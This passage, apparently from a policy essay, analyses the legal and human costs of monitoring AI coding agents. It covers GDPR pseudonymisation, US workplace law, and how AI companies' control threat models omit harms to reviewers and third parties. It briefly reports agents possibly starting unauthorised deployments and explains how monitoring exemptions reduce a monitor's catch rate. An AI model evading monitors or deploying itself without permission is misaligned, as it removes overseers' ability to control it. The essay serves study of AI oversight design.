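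Companies can also reduce what they hold by replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation). The EU Court of Justice considered the effect of this in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. After the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It removed their names and sent the coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the contributors that it would do so.

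The EU's data protection supervisor found that this broke the rules, but a lower court annulled that decision. The Court of Justice overturned the annulment and sent the case back to the lower court to settle a remaining point (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). It held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that has the key but not for the one that receives the text. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* explains that the data is not personal for Deloitte unless Deloitte can undo the coding or identify the writers by other means.

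The SRB still had to inform people, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and courts assess it from that organisation's point of view, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). The case concerned the EU's rules for its own institutions, but the GDPR uses the same definition of personal data and equivalent duties to inform.

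Constantin applies the ruling to the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations, and concludes that OpenAI's duty to inform users didn't depend on whether a contractor could identify them. This seems right. OpenAI would probably also struggle to show that the chats were anonymous to the contractors, because the memory summaries in Project Lily can be the kind of other means of identifying users that the court had in mind.

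The contractors' legal position further weakens that argument. A firm that handles data on another company's instructions is normally a "processor", and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that data that are personal for a company are also personal for its processors. Only an independent recipient can benefit from the distinction in *EDPS v SRB*.

The ruling doesn't forbid the use of contractors. The GDPR allows a company to describe the recipients of data by category, although the law firm De Bandt advises naming them. A regulator looking at OpenAI's help page would have to decide whether it told users about the recipients clearly enough and in time. An employer that sends masked coding sessions to an outside reviewer would have to tell its engineers, and the subscription company in the billing case would have to cover its AI provider in its privacy notice to subscribers.

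### A monitor that reads every coding session

Suppose a company with engineers in the EU runs a monitor on all 1,000,000 of its weekly agent sessions. It keeps every transcript for six months and lets engineering managers search them. Its computer policy says only that "use of company systems may be monitored". Its lawyers have to apply the legitimate interest test.

A company can easily defend the purpose of its monitoring if it states that purpose precisely. Preventing AI agents from misusing access is a real and lawful interest, and the GDPR's preamble recognises network security as such an interest. "Security and productivity" would be a worse statement of purpose because it combines two purposes that need different data and affect staff differently.

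Necessity depends on whether something less intrusive would work as well. Full coverage by software is easier to defend than it may seem. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 9 of the 10 harmful sessions a week, but it would catch only about 1 if it checked a random tenth of sessions. The company should still limit what agents can reach, for instance with a sandbox.

The same argument doesn't justify storing everything. At a million sessions a week, six months of storage means about 26 million transcripts. If the company deleted ordinary sessions after seven days and kept only the sessions behind the roughly 500 alerts a week that remained after filtering, storing those for six months, it would hold about 1,013,000 transcripts. It would lose some ability to detect attacks spread over several weeks. To justify keeping ordinary sessions longer, it would need evidence that such attacks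 occur and that the older transcripts would help to find them.

The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the effects on the people whose activity is logged. National Law Review notes that the EDPB warns that security measures involving extensive analysis of the content of communications can affect this balance. Engineers can expect some security checks on a company system. They are less likely to expect their own manager to search their questions to a coding agent, and the consequences for them could be serious.

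| Design choice | Hard to justify | Easier to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A general computer policy | A specific notice about software and human reading |
| Human reading | Staff browse any session | Reviewers open only alerts, starting with a summary |
| Retention | Six months for every transcript | Seven days for most, longer for alerts |
| Access | Engineering managers | A small team outside the line of management, with a record of each access |
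| Use of the log | Security, appraisal and productivity | AI control, with a written exception for serious misconduct |

The system as first designed would probably fail the test. With the choices in the last column, it would have a good chance of passing, even though the software would still read every session. Denying managers access probably matters most, because it removes the most likely harm to engineers while barely reducing safety.

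Passing this test wouldn't by itself allow the company to process the information about the colleague in hospital, because the GDPR gives health data special protection and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough. The company would also need one of a short list of exceptions, such as a duty under employment law or the need to defend a legal claim, and neither of these obviously covers routine scanning by a monitor. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rule covers the whole set. Read literally, that ruling would make it hard to keep almost any full log of conversations at work. Masking health details before storage would reduce the problem, but available filters miss many of them.

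EU governments want to relax some of these rules. In October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position that would allow some use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI, with safeguards, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that, according to the privacy group noyb, another provision would presume that companies using AI have an overriding legitimate interest. If noyb is right and the provision covers monitoring, the balancing test would start in the employer's favour. The European Parliament had not adopted its own position by late November, so the existing test still applies.

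### Monitoring in the United States

An American employer could run even the first version of this system with little legal difficulty in most states. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages but has exceptions for consent and for companies that provide the communication service. Employers commonly obtain consent through a policy that staff accept when they join. No general federal law requires employers to show that monitoring is necessary or to delete the results after a set time.

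Some US states require employers to disclose monitoring. Since 2022, private employers in New York that monitor email or internet use have had to tell new staff in writing, obtain an acknowledgement and post a notice at work. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $3,000 for a third. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. These laws help an engineer find out about the log, but they don't limit who reads it.

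Federal labour law bars employers from spying on union organising, so a company that searched its agents' transcripts to find out who was organising would break the law even if it had given notice of the monitoring.

California goes further than other states in some respects. Its privacy law has given employees of larger businesses rights to see and delete some of their data since 2023. Rules in force since January 2026 also require a risk assessment when a business systematically observes workers and uses automated processing to infer traits such as their performance. In October 2025, however, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. A control monitor that evaluates only the agent would probably not count as inferring performance under the 2026 rules, but a dashboard that used the same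 transcripts to rank engineers would.

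## Why control threat models leave these harms out

A company in Europe that monitors its staff usually has to assess how the monitoring affects them. AI companies publish at length about how their AI might cause a disaster and which safeguards would stop it, but very little about the people whose work those safeguards record. Some of the reasons for this omission are good.

### What the published threat models count

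Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its AI (2025) covered only actions by the AI that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It left out harm in which deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central part, and lesser faults in the AI, such as flattering users. Anthropic kept this scope for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the plan behind its current risk reports, deals with "catastrophic risk", by which the company means the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence.

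OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, uses lower thresholds. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

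Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers possible severe risks from the high-impact capabilities of its most advanced models. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, these risks come from misuse and from AI that is misaligned or automates AI research.

| Document | Harm in scope | Where employees or personal data come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 pilot | Actions by an AI that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe | Staff may notice an AI misbehaving while they use it |
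| Anthropic, scaling policy of July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | Staff may be malicious insiders or may report violations; privacy can justify redacting a report |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework of 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Staff can report violations |
| OpenAI, governance framework of 2026 | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | A security and privacy programme protects customers' data |
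| Google DeepMind, framework of April 2026 | Severe risks from high-impact capabilities | Google's other work on responsible AI complements the framework |

No definition in the middle column covers the harm to an engineer who loses standing because a reviewer read her session. The harm is far too small to qualify, and the AI didn't cause it.

The companies could still have considered such harms when assessing their safeguards. Anthropic requires its risk reports to describe each safeguard, discuss its effectiveness, and explain whether the benefits of its AI justify the remaining risks. OpenAI sets an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard. Neither rule requires the company to report how a safeguard affects employees or users. Anthropic does acknowledge that its safety goals can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with its commercial priorities, but those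 are burdens on the business.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". A test that broad should include harm to reviewers and to people whose data is in the logs. Including it probably wouldn't change the result, because the benefits and dangers Anthropic was weighing are much larger.

Outside assessors have used a similar scope. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR used it to judge whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. The same information might have helped to assess the effects on staff, but that wasn't METR's task.

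Anthropic's white paper on the customer data it retains is a partial exception. It contains a threat model for privacy, and its footnote about employees who opt out of monitoring shows that somebody had considered the users whose data those employees handle. Companies may also have unpublished impact assessments. So although the main published threat models leave out the harms of monitoring, this doesn't mean the companies ignore those harms.

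### Reviewers as a budget

Research on control usually has a similar structure. The researchers look for a design that makes the AI as useful as possible, keeps the chance of catastrophe below some limit, and needs no more human review than the company can supply. If d stands for a design, the problem is to

maximise U(d), subject to P(d) ≤ p and R(d) ≤ B.

U is the value of the work the agents do, and P is the chance of catastrophe, which must not exceed p. R is the hours of human review each week, and B is the hours available.

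This formula counts only the hours reviewers work, so an hour of interesting work and an hour of misery count the same. It also gives no credit for reducing their work below the limit. If the company has 60 hours available, a design that needs 59 is as good as one that needs 10, unless it also makes the agents less useful.

The formula leaves out the people in the transcripts. In the billing case, the company would get the same values of U, P and R whether or not the reviewer learned about the colleague's hospital tests.

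### Adding the people

A company could keep both limits and subtract the harm to people from the value of the agents' work:

maximise U(d) − aR(d) − bE(d).

E is the number of people whose words or records a reviewer reads in a week. The parameter a is the harm an hour of reviewing does to the reviewer, beyond what the wage makes up for, and b is the harm to each person counted in E.

Suppose a company has 60 hours for review and can choose between three designs that all keep the chance of catastrophe below its limit. In the first, reviewers read the full transcript behind each of 500 alerts a week. In the second, they start with summaries and open only 100 transcripts. The third restricts what the agents can reach, so they do less useful work but trigger only 100 alerts. As in the billing case, each opened transcript exposes three people: the engineer, a colleague and a customer. All the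 figures for value and harm are invented.

| Design | Value of agents' work per week | Hours of review | People exposed | Net value if a = $20 and b = $10 | Net value if a = $150 and b = $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | $1,000,000 | 42 | 1,500 | $984,160 | $978,700 |
| Summaries first | $990,000 | 50 | 300 | **$986,000** | $979,500 |
| Restricted agents | $985,000 | 8 | 300 | $981,840 | **$980,800** |

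Under the usual formula, the company would choose full transcripts, because the agents then do the most valuable work and the design stays within the review budget. If the company gives even modest weight to exposure, summaries become the better choice. If it also believes that reviewing does serious harm, it should restrict the agents. The chance of catastrophe stays below the same limit in all three cases.

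The result depends on the prices. With a at $20, summaries are better than full transcripts only if exposing one person does more than about $8.50 of harm. If using summaries cost the company $50,000 a week in useful work instead of $10,000, the harm per person would have to exceed about $42. A company therefore needs to decide only whether the harm is above or below the threshold where its choice would change, and can do so without knowing the exact value of privacy.

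A simple total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Exposing 1,500 people once each produces the same E as exposing 30 people 50 times each, but the 30 are much worse off. This matters for engineers who work on permissions or security tests, because monitors are more likely to flag their sessions. The company could limit how often reviewers open any one person's sessions without a specific reason.

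### Only catastrophes are in scope

The most obvious explanation for the omission is that these documents are about catastrophes. OpenAI says it sets a high bar to give the most severe risks "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Google DeepMind (2025) similarly described its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity.

The companies also leave out smaller harms caused by the AI itself, so they haven't singled out the harms of monitoring for exclusion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its preparedness framework in 2025 because the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would handle them through its other rules and investigations. thezvi, commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 report, notes that misaligned models already cause many smaller harms, which the company doesn't count in its risk estimate.

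Routine review would not do enough harm to reach these thresholds in any realistic period. At the example's figure of $10 of harm per person exposed, reaching $1 billion would take 100 million exposures, or about 1,280 years at 1,500 exposures a week. OpenAI's figure also refers to a single incident.

The rule that only catastrophes matter explains why risk reports omit these harms, but not why the formula omits them. Control researchers count lost usefulness, such as an agent taking twice as long to fix a billing fault, even though that isn't a catastrophe either. They already weigh one ordinary drawback of their safeguards against another, so the rule can't be the reason they leave out the harm to people.

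The scope of these frameworks can also change. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 but included "harmful manipulation" in its 2026 governance framework, probably because the European code it was following lists manipulation as a risk. Lawmakers could bring other harms into the frameworks in the same way.

### Only the AI counts as a source of harm

Anthropic's sabotage reports explicitly address harm caused largely by the AI's own actions. People do the monitoring, so its effects fall outside the analysis even if they are serious.

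Elsewhere, the companies do treat people as sources of harm. OpenAI plans safeguards against malicious users as well as misaligned models. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers should restrict even the employees with the most access, including the chief executive. The white paper on retained data also addresses what the company's own reviewers might do.

These people all break rules. An insider who steals a model does, and so does a reviewer who browses transcripts out of curiosity. But the reviewer in the billing case followed every rule and still learned about his colleague's health. An employer that lawfully uses transcripts to rank its engineers breaks no rules either, although it may harm them more than a curious reviewer would.

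Threat models come from security work, which aims to stop an adversary, so it isn't surprising that they leave these harms out. But in February, Anthropic listed innocent mistakes by AI in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. By August the company had excluded honest mistakes, according to thezvi, who argues that incidental harm by AI can be just as important. If an AI's honest mistakes are hard to keep in a threat model, the side effects of a safeguard that works as intended will be even harder to include.

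### Other departments are expected to handle the rest

A safety team may reasonably expect lawyers and personnel staff to look after employees. Anthropic says its scaling policy isn't meant to cover all of the company's obligations, and that it will address legal requirements beyond the policy in separate documents. It also refers readers to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI has a security and privacy programme that follows international standards.

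Control researchers have good reason to leave these harms to other specialists. A researcher who can tell whether an AI is hiding its intentions may know nothing about the health effects of repetitive work. European Union law also requires somebody to assess these harms.

The arrangement works only if the other department learns about the choices that matter. In the earlier example, adjusting the monitor's sensitivity to lower the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would cut false alerts from 10,000 a week to 1,000. Because sensitivity looks like a technical setting, a lawyer who approved "automated monitoring with limited human review" might never hear that the control team had changed it.

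The department's task may also be too narrow to cover these harms. OpenAI describes its programme as protecting important assets, including customers' data, from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise. A control reviewer has authorised access, so preventing unauthorised access does not protect an engineer whose employer has allowed a colleague to read her session.

Outsiders can't tell how well the departments work together, because the companies don't publish most of the relevant documents. A good test would be whether a privacy or personnel specialist can stop a change to the monitor or only comment on it afterwards.

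### The harms have no common unit

There is no agreed way to add up harms such as an engineer's embarrassment and a reviewer's boredom and weigh them against the risk of catastrophe. Hours of review are easy to count, which may be why the formula includes them but not the reviewer's wellbeing. OpenAI also requires the risks it tracks most closely to be measurable, meaning that tests of an AI's capabilities can show how close the danger is. Monitoring's effects on staff don't meet this requirement, because no test of a model can show how its monitor affects them.

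This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the companies can't measure the chance of catastrophe precisely either. In its pilot, Anthropic said it didn't understand the possible routes to disaster well enough to agree on a precise probability. It called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and gave its reasons. A company could describe the harm to reviewers just as loosely and still learn something.

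The company could also measure each part separately, in its own unit, by counting the sessions that people open, the hours each reviewer works and the days it keeps a transcript. It needs weights such as a and b only when reducing one harm increases another or makes the agents less useful. Even then, it could set a limit instead, such as 300 people exposed a week.

### People as parts of the system

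The last explanation concerns where researchers draw the boundary of the system they study. In their 2019 paper *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Andrew Selbst and colleagues described the "framing trap", the mistake of drawing that boundary so narrowly that the social effects an engineer cares about depend on something outside it.

Selbst and colleagues, writing about fairness in machine learning, give the example of software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, which some courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. Engineers can test whether the scores are equally accurate for different groups. But a judge makes the decision, and might follow the software's advice for some defendants and override it for others. The court's decisions could therefore be unfair even if the scores passed every test of fairness. To find out whether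 the decisions are fair, the engineers would have to study the judge and the court as well as the software.

AI control researchers typically include the agent, the monitor and the reviewer in their threat models. They model the reviewer as a component that receives an alert and returns a verdict, with limited capacity and some rate of error. The engineer supplies instructions. They leave out the colleague and the customer, although information about both passes through the system.

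If this explanation is right, we would expect researchers to consider a reviewer's condition mainly when it affects the verdict. The evidence mostly fits. The UK AI Security Institute's suggestion about time pressure concerned how accurately people judge alerts. The documents in the earlier table mention employees mainly as people who might notice, report or cause a problem. But Hossain and colleagues recorded their volunteers' mistakes and also asked how demanding the work was, so this kind of research can also examine how the work affects reviewers.

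This seems to best explain why the formula lacks these terms, while the focus on catastrophe best explains why the risk reports omit these harms. The framing also makes the omission hard to notice, because a researcher who has written "60 hours of review" into a model may feel she has already accounted for the reviewers.

### The case for a narrow threat model

A narrow threat model is easier to check. METR could examine four companies in a single pilot because it asked one well-defined question about AI agents. Anthropic lists eight ways misaligned AI might contribute to a catastrophe, so a critic can go through the list and identify weak arguments, as thezvi does. The August report is already 186 pages long, and sections on working conditions, data protection and staff morale would take up reviewers' time and require expertise many of them lack.

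Including these harms in a threat model could also give AI companies an excuse to monitor less, which they already have commercial reasons to do because monitoring costs money and annoys customers. A company that could weigh privacy against the risk of catastrophe might defend a weak safeguard by saying it protects privacy. A fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe makes that harder.

These harms are also smaller in scale than the catastrophes AI control is meant to prevent. Kolt (2024) argues that policymakers must deal with present problems such as privacy but also prepare for larger ones, because overlooking rare catastrophes does serious harm. The danger that AI control addresses isn't purely hypothetical. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, though not ones that would be very hard to shut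 down.

Even a tiny reduction in the chance of catastrophe can outweigh the harms of monitoring. With a at $20 and b at $10, reading full transcripts does about $824,000 of harm a year in the example. Suppose the monitoring lowers the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster by 1 in 100,000. The expected benefit is

$200 billion ÷ 100,000 = $2 million a year,

or more than twice the harm. For a disaster that threatened human survival, a far smaller reduction would be enough. Most engineers would probably accept that a stranger may occasionally read their sessions if the alternative were a real increase in the risk of mass death.

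This is a strong argument for monitoring over no monitoring, but it doesn't justify reading full transcripts if summaries would be equally safe. In the example, starting with summaries would provide the same $2 million benefit and do only $208,000 of harm a year. The size of the catastrophe matters only when a company has to choose between safety and privacy.

Kolt also observes that market forces are unlikely to prevent the diffuse harms AI developers cause to society, because those harms fall on others. He is writing about large-scale risks, but the same reasoning applies to the billing case, where the company pays for the reviewer's six minutes and the colleague loses privacy. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore tend to expose too many people, even if its threat model is otherwise excellent.

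### How the harms come back as safety problems

Leaving people out can also make the estimate of catastrophic risk wrong. P(d) depends on how employees, customers and reviewers respond to the design, and they may not respond as the designers assumed.

Employees can seek exemptions from monitoring, which reduce the share of harmful sessions it catches. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions it checks, but a tenth of all sessions are exempt and equally likely to be harmful, it catches only 81 per cent of all harmful sessions. Anthropic's opt-out also reduced coverage, although the company hasn't said how many sessions it excluded.

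Customers can also refuse a safeguard. After business customers objected to the 30-day rule, Anthropic waived it for some of them while it built an alternative. The safeguard was temporarily weaker for those customers because the original design took too little account of their duties to their own clients.

Reviewers usually can't refuse the work, but they make mistakes when they're tired. Experiments on spotting rare targets and the real faults that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed both suggest that a company shouldn't assume people review as well in the last hour of a long queue as in the first. A design that meets its budget of review hours could still miss its safety target if it uses those hours badly.

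Even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe therefore has a reason to study these harms. The evidence is better for some effects than for others. Exemptions and customers' objections have already changed what Anthropic monitors, but nobody has measured how often overloaded control reviewers miss real alerts.

This argument protects people only if they can affect safety. The colleague in hospital can't opt out, and the customer doesn't know the transcript exists. Reading about them doesn't make the monitoring less effective, so a company that cared only about P would have no reason to stop. It might even abolish exemptions, which would improve coverage and leave the engineers worse off. The reason to count the colleague and the customer therefore has to be the harm to them.

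A company could keep its threat model limited to catastrophe and publish a short, separate account of how its safeguards affect people, checked by someone with expertise in privacy and working conditions. Anthropic already publishes a risk report every three to six months that discusses how effective its safeguards are. The separate account could appear on the same schedule and state how many sessions people opened, how many hours each reviewer worked, how long the company kept the transcripts and whether anyone used them for another purpose. Because these figures wouldn't enter the risk estimate, the company couldn't use them to excuse a weak safeguard.
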